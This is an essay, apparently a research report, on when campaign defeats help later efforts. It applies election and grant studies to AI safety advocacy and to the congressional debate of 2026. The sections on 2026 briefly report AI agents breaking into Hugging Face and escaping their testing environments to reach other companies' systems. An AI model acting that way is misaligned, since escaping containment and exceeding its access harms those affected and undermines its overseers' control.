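| Brazilian mayors, close second | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Indian state assemblies, close third | 31.9% | 7.8% |
| Indian state assemblies, close second | 36.3% | 11.2% |

Brazilian candidates who narrowly finished second were nearly twice as likely to win the next election as those who narrowly finished third. Runners-up ran again more often, but the researchers estimate that this does not explain all of their additional victories.

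News coverage doesn't seem to explain the runner-up's advantage either. Canadian newspapers mentioned close second- and third-place candidates about equally often, both after the election and before the next one. In Brazil and India, the effect was no larger in places with more radio or newspapers. Anagol and Fujiwara think coordination is a better explanation. Voters who dislike the winner need to agree on one challenger, and the runner-up is the obvious choice. In 144 close Brazilian races, neighborhoods that had favored the third-place candidate later moved toward the runner-up. The advantage was larger when the second- and third-place candidates came from parties with similar platforms, and coming third instead of fourth made no difference.

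Visibility therefore seems to help a loser mainly when it marks them as the person to unite behind. Something similar may have helped Scott Wiener after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, because Wiener was the obvious legislator to write an AI safety law when Newsom needed one he could support.

The finding is less encouraging for Carrick Flynn's supporters, who took hope from his second place. Anagol and Fujiwara left out American elections because they have few serious third candidates, though a crowded primary is closer to a Brazilian mayoral race than most American contests are. Their evidence suggests that Flynn might have had an advantage over the third-place candidate if both had run again. But the study compares only losing candidates, so it cannot show whether running was better than staying out. Even in Brazil, about 60 percent of close runners-up did not run in the next election,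 and more than four in five did not win it.

### Grants, start-ups and terrorist attacks

Persistence has a good reputation partly because the people who recommend it have usually succeeded. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three large sets of records: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 58,111 start-ups with venture capital, and 170,350 terrorist attacks by 3,178 organizations. Success meant winning the grant, taking the company public or selling it at a high price, or killing at least one person. The researchers classified people and organizations as never succeeding if they had made no attempt for at least five years after their last failure.

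This second group was about as large as the one that eventually succeeded, and its members had failed about as many times, so the winners had not simply tried for longer. The quality of first attempts was also indistinguishable between the groups. Eventual winners came back faster after each failure and improved by their second attempt, although the evidence of early improvement was weaker for grants than for attacks. The others neither sped up nor improved. Given one eventual grant winner and one applicant who never won, a statistical model that used only the timing of their first three failures could identify the winner about 70 percent of the time.

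Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt consists of separate parts. A grant application has a budget and a data plan, and a ballot campaign has a legal text, a message and a donor list. Each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. Before trying again, people look back over their last *k* attempts and find the best version of each part, with score x\*. They then reuse that version or make a new one, whose score is random. The chance that they make a new one is

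p = (1 − x\*)^α.

People therefore tend to keep good parts and redo bad ones, and a higher α makes them more willing to leave a good part alone. If they draw on no past attempts (*k* = 0), they learn nothing and start from scratch each time. In the model, sustained improvement starts abruptly once *k* passes 1/α, rather than growing steadily with *k*. Below that threshold, quality rises a little and then stagnates, while above it, attempts keep getting better and quicker. Raising *k* further soon brings no additional gain.

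With α at 0.6, the value used in the simulations, the threshold is about 1.7. Somebody who considers only the last attempt (*k* = 1) stagnates, somebody who considers the last two keeps improving, and considering three is as good as remembering everything. This is because good work can get lost. A part with a score of 0.9 has about a one in four chance of being redone, and nine times out of ten the new version is worse. When *k* is 1, a single bad revision erases the good version from memory, but when *k* is 2, the person would have to redo the part twice in a row, which has about a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

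Yin and colleagues use patterns that the model predicts to infer how many past failures these applicants, founders or terrorists considered. Nobody measured this directly, and other causes could produce similar patterns. For example, a scientist with a supportive department can both reapply sooner and write a better application.

The model still describes some second campaigns well. Wiener kept some parts of SB 1047 and replaced others when he wrote SB 53, and California's nonsmoking activists revised Proposition 5 in much the same way. But political campaigns rarely get many attempts, and election calendars limit how quickly they can return. Their opponents also learn, so a message that scored 0.9 last time may score much lower once they have an answer to it. Of the three sets of records, only the terrorism records involve an opponent trying to make the next attempt fail.

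### Improvement and attrition

A group's average performance can rise after a loss even if no one in it improved. Suppose ten canvassers each talk to 100 voters. Five of them persuade 10 voters each and the other five persuade 20 each, for an average of 15. If the five weaker canvassers quit after a defeat, the average rises to 20, but the team now persuades 100 voters in total instead of 150. People who see only the canvassers who stayed will think they learned from losing.

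In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) tried to separate improvement from attrition. They studied junior scientists whose NIH applications had scored just below the funding cutoff (623) or just above it (561). The two groups looked alike beforehand. Over the next ten years, a near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

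The near-miss scientists who remained did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were hits, meaning they were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. To test whether departures explained the gap, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of members. They removed those with the most papers and the fewest hits, to make the remaining winners' hit rate as high as possible. The near-miss group still had a higher hit rate, so attrition alone probably does not explain the difference.

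This is some of the best evidence that a setback can improve people, but a movement also has to count the people who left. Suppose 80 of every 100 narrow winners stayed active, compared with 69 of every 100 who narrowly missed, and each person who stayed published ten papers in the first five years. The winners would produce about 106 hits and the near-miss group about 111. The near-miss group's lead of 21 percent per paper would shrink to about 4 percent for the whole group, assuming those who left published no hits.

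The scientists' setback was also milder than most campaign defeats. A typical grant was worth $1.3 million, but the near-miss group received only $270,000 less per person from the NIH over five years, so many of its members must have won other grants fairly soon. The researchers found that changes in topic, collaborators or institution didn't explain the improvement, so the study gives campaign managers little to copy.

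Narrow political losses, such as the veto of SB 1047 or the vote for Proposition 8, are the closest parallels to the cases Wang and colleagues studied. A rout like the first vote at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse is much less similar. Attrition may also work differently in politics. The most skilled people often have the most other job offers, so a campaign could lose its best staff first after a defeat.

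### Where the cases disagree with the studies

In Yin and colleagues' data, early improvement distinguished eventual winners from the rest, but that pattern is hard to find in the repeated votes. California's nonsmoking activists did no better in their second statewide vote, and the autoworkers in Chattanooga did only slightly better in theirs, yet both causes later won. The union at Bessemer improved far more but is still not recognized. Four or five famous campaigns cannot overturn a pattern in hundreds of thousands of records, and vote shares depend on many things besides the quality of a campaign. But both winners did more than adjust their next campaign. The nonsmoking activists turned to city councils, and the autoworkers changed their union's leadership.

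Yin and colleagues could not observe moves of that kind. They counted a scientist who gave up on the NIH and found money elsewhere as never having succeeded, and the same rule would apply to the activists who abandoned statewide votes after 1980. Their data are better suited to studying who wins by repeating an attempt than to judging who was right to stop.

The experiments on protesters also suggest that failure makes radical tactics more attractive, whereas the leaders in several of the cases became more moderate. Wiener weakened his bill, and the marriage movement changed its message to appeal to undecided voters. Both findings may be right, because a leader who needs a majority or a governor's signature has reasons to compromise that a supporter answering a survey does not. The tobacco movement split in this way over the 1997 settlement.

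A harder conflict is over what leaders should tell people who have just lost. In Thomas and colleagues' simulation, protesters stay active if they can see a failure as a success. Marshall Ganz tells organizers never to pretend that a loss is a win. Yin and colleagues' model provides another reason for his advice, since people who misjudge which parts of a campaign were good will keep the wrong ones. Kim Voss's work on the Knights of Labor suggests a way to resolve the conflict, because leaders can admit a defeat and still tell a story that gives members a reason to continue. Anger over the lawsuit seems to have given some of the German students such a reason.

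## When defeats help AI safety advocacy

In the seven cases, the campaigners' next success came anywhere from a few months to two decades after the defeat, and some are still waiting. The last column of the table gives the best explanation, other than the defeat, for what followed.

| Case | What the campaign built | What lasted, and the vehicle | Adverse precedent | Counter-mobilization | Years to next success | Strongest rival explanation |
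|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage lawsuits | Legal arguments, later a network of lawyers | Almost nothing from 1972; after Hawaii, experience at GLAD and Freedom to Marry | *Baker*, until 2015 | Federal and state marriage laws, mostly after court wins | 21 after *Baker*; under 1 after the Sixth Circuit loss | Rising public support |
| Marriage votes in California and Maine | Message research, canvassing methods, supporters | Research and money at Freedom to Marry; local campaigners at EqualityMaine | Constitutional ban in California; none in Maine | Opponents reused their message and consultant | 5 in California, through the courts; 3 in Maine | Rising public support |
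| Tobacco control | Mailing list, model ordinance, draft federal law | List and organizers at Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights; federal text through Congress and Matthew Myers's group | None from the votes | Industry campaigns to override city laws | Under 1 in cities after 1980; 11 in Congress | New evidence on secondhand smoke |
| Goldwater and Dean | Donor lists, software, trained staff | Donors at Viguerie's firm; software at Blue State Digital | None, though Medicare followed Goldwater's landslide | No clear case | 2 after Goldwater; 4 after Dean | Growth of direct mail; Obama's own appeal |
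| Union elections | Experienced workers, a local branch | Local 42 in Chattanooga; the workers' committee in Bessemer | Twelve-month bar on a new vote | Campaigns by employers and politicians | 10 after the first Volkswagen vote; none yet in Bessemer | Strike gains in 2023 |
| California's vetoed AI bill | Bill text, a coalition | Both, through Senator Wiener and the sponsors | None | New lobbyists and super PACs | 1 | Other pressure for a transparency law |
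| Flynn and Bores | Donors, volunteers, campaign lessons | Written lessons; no trace of the lists | None | Outside groups backing their rivals | None yet for either | Public anger at data centers, which may explain the industry's retreat |

Five conditions account for much of the difference between the defeats that helped and those that did not:

- A vehicle survives the loss.
- Another round comes while the people and lists are still usable.
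- The loss teaches something specific.
- It creates no binding precedent.
- Opponents do not gain more from the fight than the losers do.

*Baker* failed on every count, while Maine's 2009 vote met nearly all of them.

Each condition has an exception, though. After Goldwater's campaign closed, an outsider made use of its donors. The failed tobacco bill was still usable after 11 years, since legal text stays useful longer than a volunteer list. The couples' lawyers learned nothing they needed from the Sixth Circuit loss, but it got them to the Supreme Court. *Bowers* set a binding precedent, but activists worked around it in the states. Tobacco companies won laws in many states that blocked local rules, but activists kept winning in cities elsewhere.

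The conditions also do not guarantee a later win. The union at Bessemer kept its committee and got a second vote within a year, but it is still not recognized. Washington State approved same-sex marriage in 2012 without having lost a marriage vote first. The conditions therefore help predict whether a cause can use what a defeat leaves behind, but they do not show that the cause needed the defeat.

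### Which groups were still active in 2026

On 16 September 2026, 20 organizations sent the Senate's leaders a letter about AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it, published the text. All three sponsors of the vetoed California bill were still represented. Encode signed directly, the Center for AI Safety through its Action Fund, and Economic Security California Action through its national affiliate. The Secure AI Project, which joined the sponsors for SB 53, also signed, as did Alex Bores, less than three months after losing his primary.

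Signing a letter takes little effort, so the signatures show only that these groups survived and still cared about the subject, not how many of their staff had stayed. There is a better record for at least one person, Nathan Calvin. He led work on the vetoed bill at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, and then moved to Encode, where he became "a central figure behind California's SB 53," according to Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. His knowledge stayed with the cause although he changed employers, much as Howard Dean's staff took theirs to new firms.

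The letter called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to Senator Scott Wiener's press release. Mandatory audits had already failed twice in California, but it is easier to recover from defeat in one state when 49 other legislatures can consider the same proposal.

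### What became of the Center for AI Policy

By contrast, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, ran out of money without ever losing a vote on its own legislation. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a federal office to oversee them.

A former employee describes the center's work in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post written after the center closed. In two years the staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides, and three offices accepted their edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. The author says nobody really knows how much the work achieved, because the center was mainly building relationships for "a critical moment" later.

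The Center for AI Policy's staff dispersed. The center reports on its website that it has stopped most of its work, but that many key team members would gladly return if someone funded it. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the center, is now a research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers (MATS, *Jason Green-Lowe*). A network for young advocates continued, as did a free service in which Green-Lowe and volunteer experts comment on draft laws.

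The documents lasted better. The website still has the policy papers, and the former employee put together a package of internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor. In its last normal week, the center finished estimating what its model bill would cost to carry out, according to Kraus in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. But the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing such a bill, and thought this was one of the biggest losses from the closure.

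The center's contacts probably fared worst. A relationship with a congressional aide belongs mostly to the person who built it, and the center named nobody in its notices who took those relationships over. About a year after the center closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Congress began to pay attention. The center had prepared for this sort of moment, but its name is not on the September letter. By then, senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models. The center had proposed such a power, but others had proposed similar ones, and there is no sign that anyone took the idea from the center's draft.

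Donors may have had good reasons to stop. The former employee concedes that the center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding team members early. But by Green-Lowe's figures, a team of ten cost about $1.6 million a year, so the $19 million that pro-safety groups spent on the Bores race could have funded that team, or a better-run group doing the same work, for nearly 12 years.

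The California coalition's organizations survived the defeat of their bill, while the center closed even though it hadn't lost a campaign. Two examples are not conclusive, but they suggest that donors who want an organization to survive a defeat should first ask how it will fund next year's salaries.

### Precedent and opponents

A veto doesn't block later bills, so Wiener could introduce a new one as soon as the next session opened, and legislators in other states could copy the old one. A federal law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place would pose a different legal danger to AI safety advocates. Like *Baker*, it would apply everywhere at once, and Congress seldom repeals laws it has passed.

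The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried for such a law more than once. After the Senate rejected a moratorium in July 2025, supporters tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill that December, but lawmakers kept it out, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would also override state laws, but it would impose real duties in exchange.

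A weak victory can add to this danger as much as a defeat can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law is too weak to be the national rule, citing what the state's own working group said about the limits of transparency. If Congress adopted SB 53's terms and barred states from exceeding them, the compromise that followed the veto would become the most any state could require.

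Opponents have gained strength since the veto. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. That was nearly 170 percent more than three years earlier, which implies about 1,300 then. Opponents also had much more money than the pro-safety side. By February 2026, the super PAC network Leading the Future publicly claimed $125 million and Meta's super PACs claimed $65 million, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

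The California campaign probably provoked only a small part of this. Many of those lobbyists work on subsidies, data centers or copyright, and an industry growing this fast would have hired them anyway. The super PACs are a more direct response to state safety bills. Even so, opponents had not won a ban on state laws by the end of 2026, and the condition about opponents is better judged by what they win than by what they spend.

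### How many rounds are left

AI safety advocates may have less time to recover from defeats than campaigners did in most of the older cases. Marriage campaigners and nonsmoking activists could lose, regroup and try again over decades. Many people who work on AI safety think that systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years, and a law passed afterward may be of little use.

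If a cause has the same chance q of winning in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of winning at least one of n rounds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose a defeat raises q, the chance of winning each later round, from 10 to 15 percent (both figures are invented). With five rounds to come, the chance of winning at least once rises from about 41 to 56 percent. With one round to come, it rises by only 5 percentage points. Advocates learn the same lessons in both cases, but in the second they have only one chance to use them.

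This still overstates the value of the defeat, because the losing fight may use up a round. The last column of the next table shows the results if the cause uses its first round on a fight it cannot win and then has a 15 percent chance of winning each later round.

| Rounds left | 10% in every round | 15% in every round | No chance in the first round, then 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
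| 2 | 19.0% | 27.8% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 38.6% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 55.6% | 47.8% |

With five rounds left, the hopeless fight raises the total chance of success from 41 to about 48 percent. With three left it makes almost no difference, and with two it lowers the total. The benefit also depends on how long the cause keeps its advantage. If the advantage lasts only one round after the defeat and the chance per round then falls back to 10 percent, the total over five later rounds is about 44 percent instead of 56.

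People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore plan on fewer attempts, and the number depends on where they campaign. Five years include five annual legislative sessions in California but only two or three Congresses. The tobacco bill took 11 years and the Volkswagen campaign took ten, which is longer than many of these people think they have.

A short deadline also makes a later win worth less than a win now. In the earlier rule, d is the value of a later win as a fraction of the value of a win now. As d approaches zero, the rule reduces to w > c, so a campaign is worthwhile only if its chance of winning now exceeds its cost. Urgency can justify a campaign with a small chance of winning, but not a hopeless one run for its lessons, because there may be no time to use them.

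Advocates can reasonably reply that chances to pass a law come irregularly, and that an accident can suddenly create a large one that only a prepared group can use. Green-Lowe argued that the movement had already wasted one such chance in the spring of 2023, when warnings about AI alarmed Congress but advocates had neither a concrete bill nor the contacts to promote one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the reply matters. Suppose one round is left, with an even chance of an incident before it. A law can pass only if the incident happens, and then a prepared group has a 40 percent chance of passing one, compared with 10 percent for an unprepared group. Preparation therefore raises the total chance from 5 to 20 percent, about as large a gain as the defeat produced over five ordinary rounds.

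### Congress after the incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 tested this reply. The Hugging Face break-in was one incident, and Anthropic also reported that its own agents had escaped their testing environments and reached other companies' systems. In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly that their products might threaten human survival.

Some of the federal proposals predated these events. A draft bill that Axios' *AI+ Government* described in early June would have required "large frontier developers" to write risk plans before releasing new models and report "critical safety incidents" to a federal AI center. Both terms appear in SB 53, so the California law's language had reached Congress before the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had a bill to create a federal program for evaluating AI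 systems.

The incidents and warnings drew attention to such bills. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, citing the "rogue AI agent swarms." Representative Ted Lieu began promoting again the bill he had with Representative Nathaniel Moran to require a human-operated "kill switch." Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte did the same for a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Each pair includes a Democrat and a Republican.

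The bill most likely to become law that year was one that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have legally required AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. The draft went further than SB 53 and was closer to the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed.

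The chance passed quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far it should go. On 16 September, the date of the coalition's letter, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the time for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut." By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

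Advocates had draft language, sympathetic legislators and a working coalition, but did not get a law. Senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. More preparation by advocates could not have removed those obstacles in three weeks.

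In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports, let the government act against dangerous models in an emergency, and leave states free to pass stronger rules. In the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), two of the three sponsors cite recent incidents. The outline matches the coalition's letter on state laws, but it came two months later, and nothing public shows that the letter influenced it.

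On the same day, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of the risks (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The caucus plans to have developers and independent experts brief members soon after serious incidents. It could give AI safety the organized group it lacked in Congress, because its members will still be there when a particular bill fails or an advocacy group closes.

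The incidents largely determined when Congress took notice, and earlier work supplied some of the text, so advocates can fairly claim that preparation helped to that extent. But the federal drafts seem to draw more on laws that passed in the states than on the bill that failed, and a group can write a bill and get to know congressional aides without first losing a campaign. The reply is a strong argument for paying policy staff through quiet years. It supports a losing campaign only if the campaign builds something the staff could not have built on their own.

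The next legislative fight will come soon, with Democrats taking control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That support is only a limited advantage, because almost anyone can favor guardrails in general. Most Californians favored SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and Trump can likewise veto whatever the new Congress passes.

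### Waiting or fighting early

The first argument for waiting is that advocates can lose credibility. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A group that uses that time on a bill with no chance of passing, or on a prediction that soon looks foolish, may not get another meeting.

The former employee of the Center for AI Policy also takes seriously the dangers that an early campaign can turn AI safety into one party's cause or lock in a flawed law. Partisan labeling would be especially harmful now, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A flawed law would be hard to remove, since Congress has on average fully repealed less than one law per two-year term. An early campaign can also strengthen the opposition of people who might otherwise have accepted modest rules. Instead of confronting them, advocates could follow Transformer's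 *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, which suggests treating politicians' interest in AI safety as fixed and finding proposals that also serve goals they already have.

Waiting also has drawbacks, though. As the former employee points out, AI was going to become a party issue with or without safety advocates, and the number of industry lobbyists was growing before most of these campaigns began. Even modest proposals don't pass without effort. Rules requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA are inexpensive and have support among experts, yet *The current bottleneck is political will* notes that they are still not mandatory. When Congress considered a screening bill in 2024, the Center for AI Policy was the only group listed as endorsing it. An early fight can also change what officials feel they must offer, as it did in California, where the governor's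 veto came with a promise of an alternative.

The evidence supports campaigning early where a win is possible and a loss would not bind anyone. State legislatures fit because they meet often and a defeat in one leaves the others free to act. The evidence gives much less support to a doomed national campaign by a group with six months of funding. Such a group can expect few further campaigns and may close before they begin.

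### Questions to answer before the campaign starts

Advocates who expect to justify a defeat by pointing to the capacity it built can write down their answers to these questions before the vote, so that donors can check them afterward.

1. **Who will hold the supporter list, the draft bill and the contacts on the day after a loss?** The answer should name an organization or official that has agreed to do so, and say who will pay the staff for the following year.
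2. **When is the next round, and how many are likely before a law would come too late?** With only one or two left, the campaign needs a real chance of winning this one.
3. **What could the campaign learn only by fighting?** A poll, a small public test of support or a local campaign may teach the same thing for less.
4. **What could opponents win that would bind later campaigns?** A federal law overriding the states is the main example for AI safety.
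5. **What will opponents build because of this fight that they would not build anyway?** If a super PAC is already raising money, the campaign has less to lose by provoking it.
6. **What chance of winning does somebody outside the cause give it?** Supporters' own forecasts may be too hopeful, as they probably were for Carrick Flynn.
7. **What result would count against the claim that the loss helped?** A campaign might decide that it has failed to lose forward if fewer than a third of its trained volunteers are active six months later, or if no legislator will reintroduce the bill. It should choose the numbers before the vote, when nobody yet needs an excuse.
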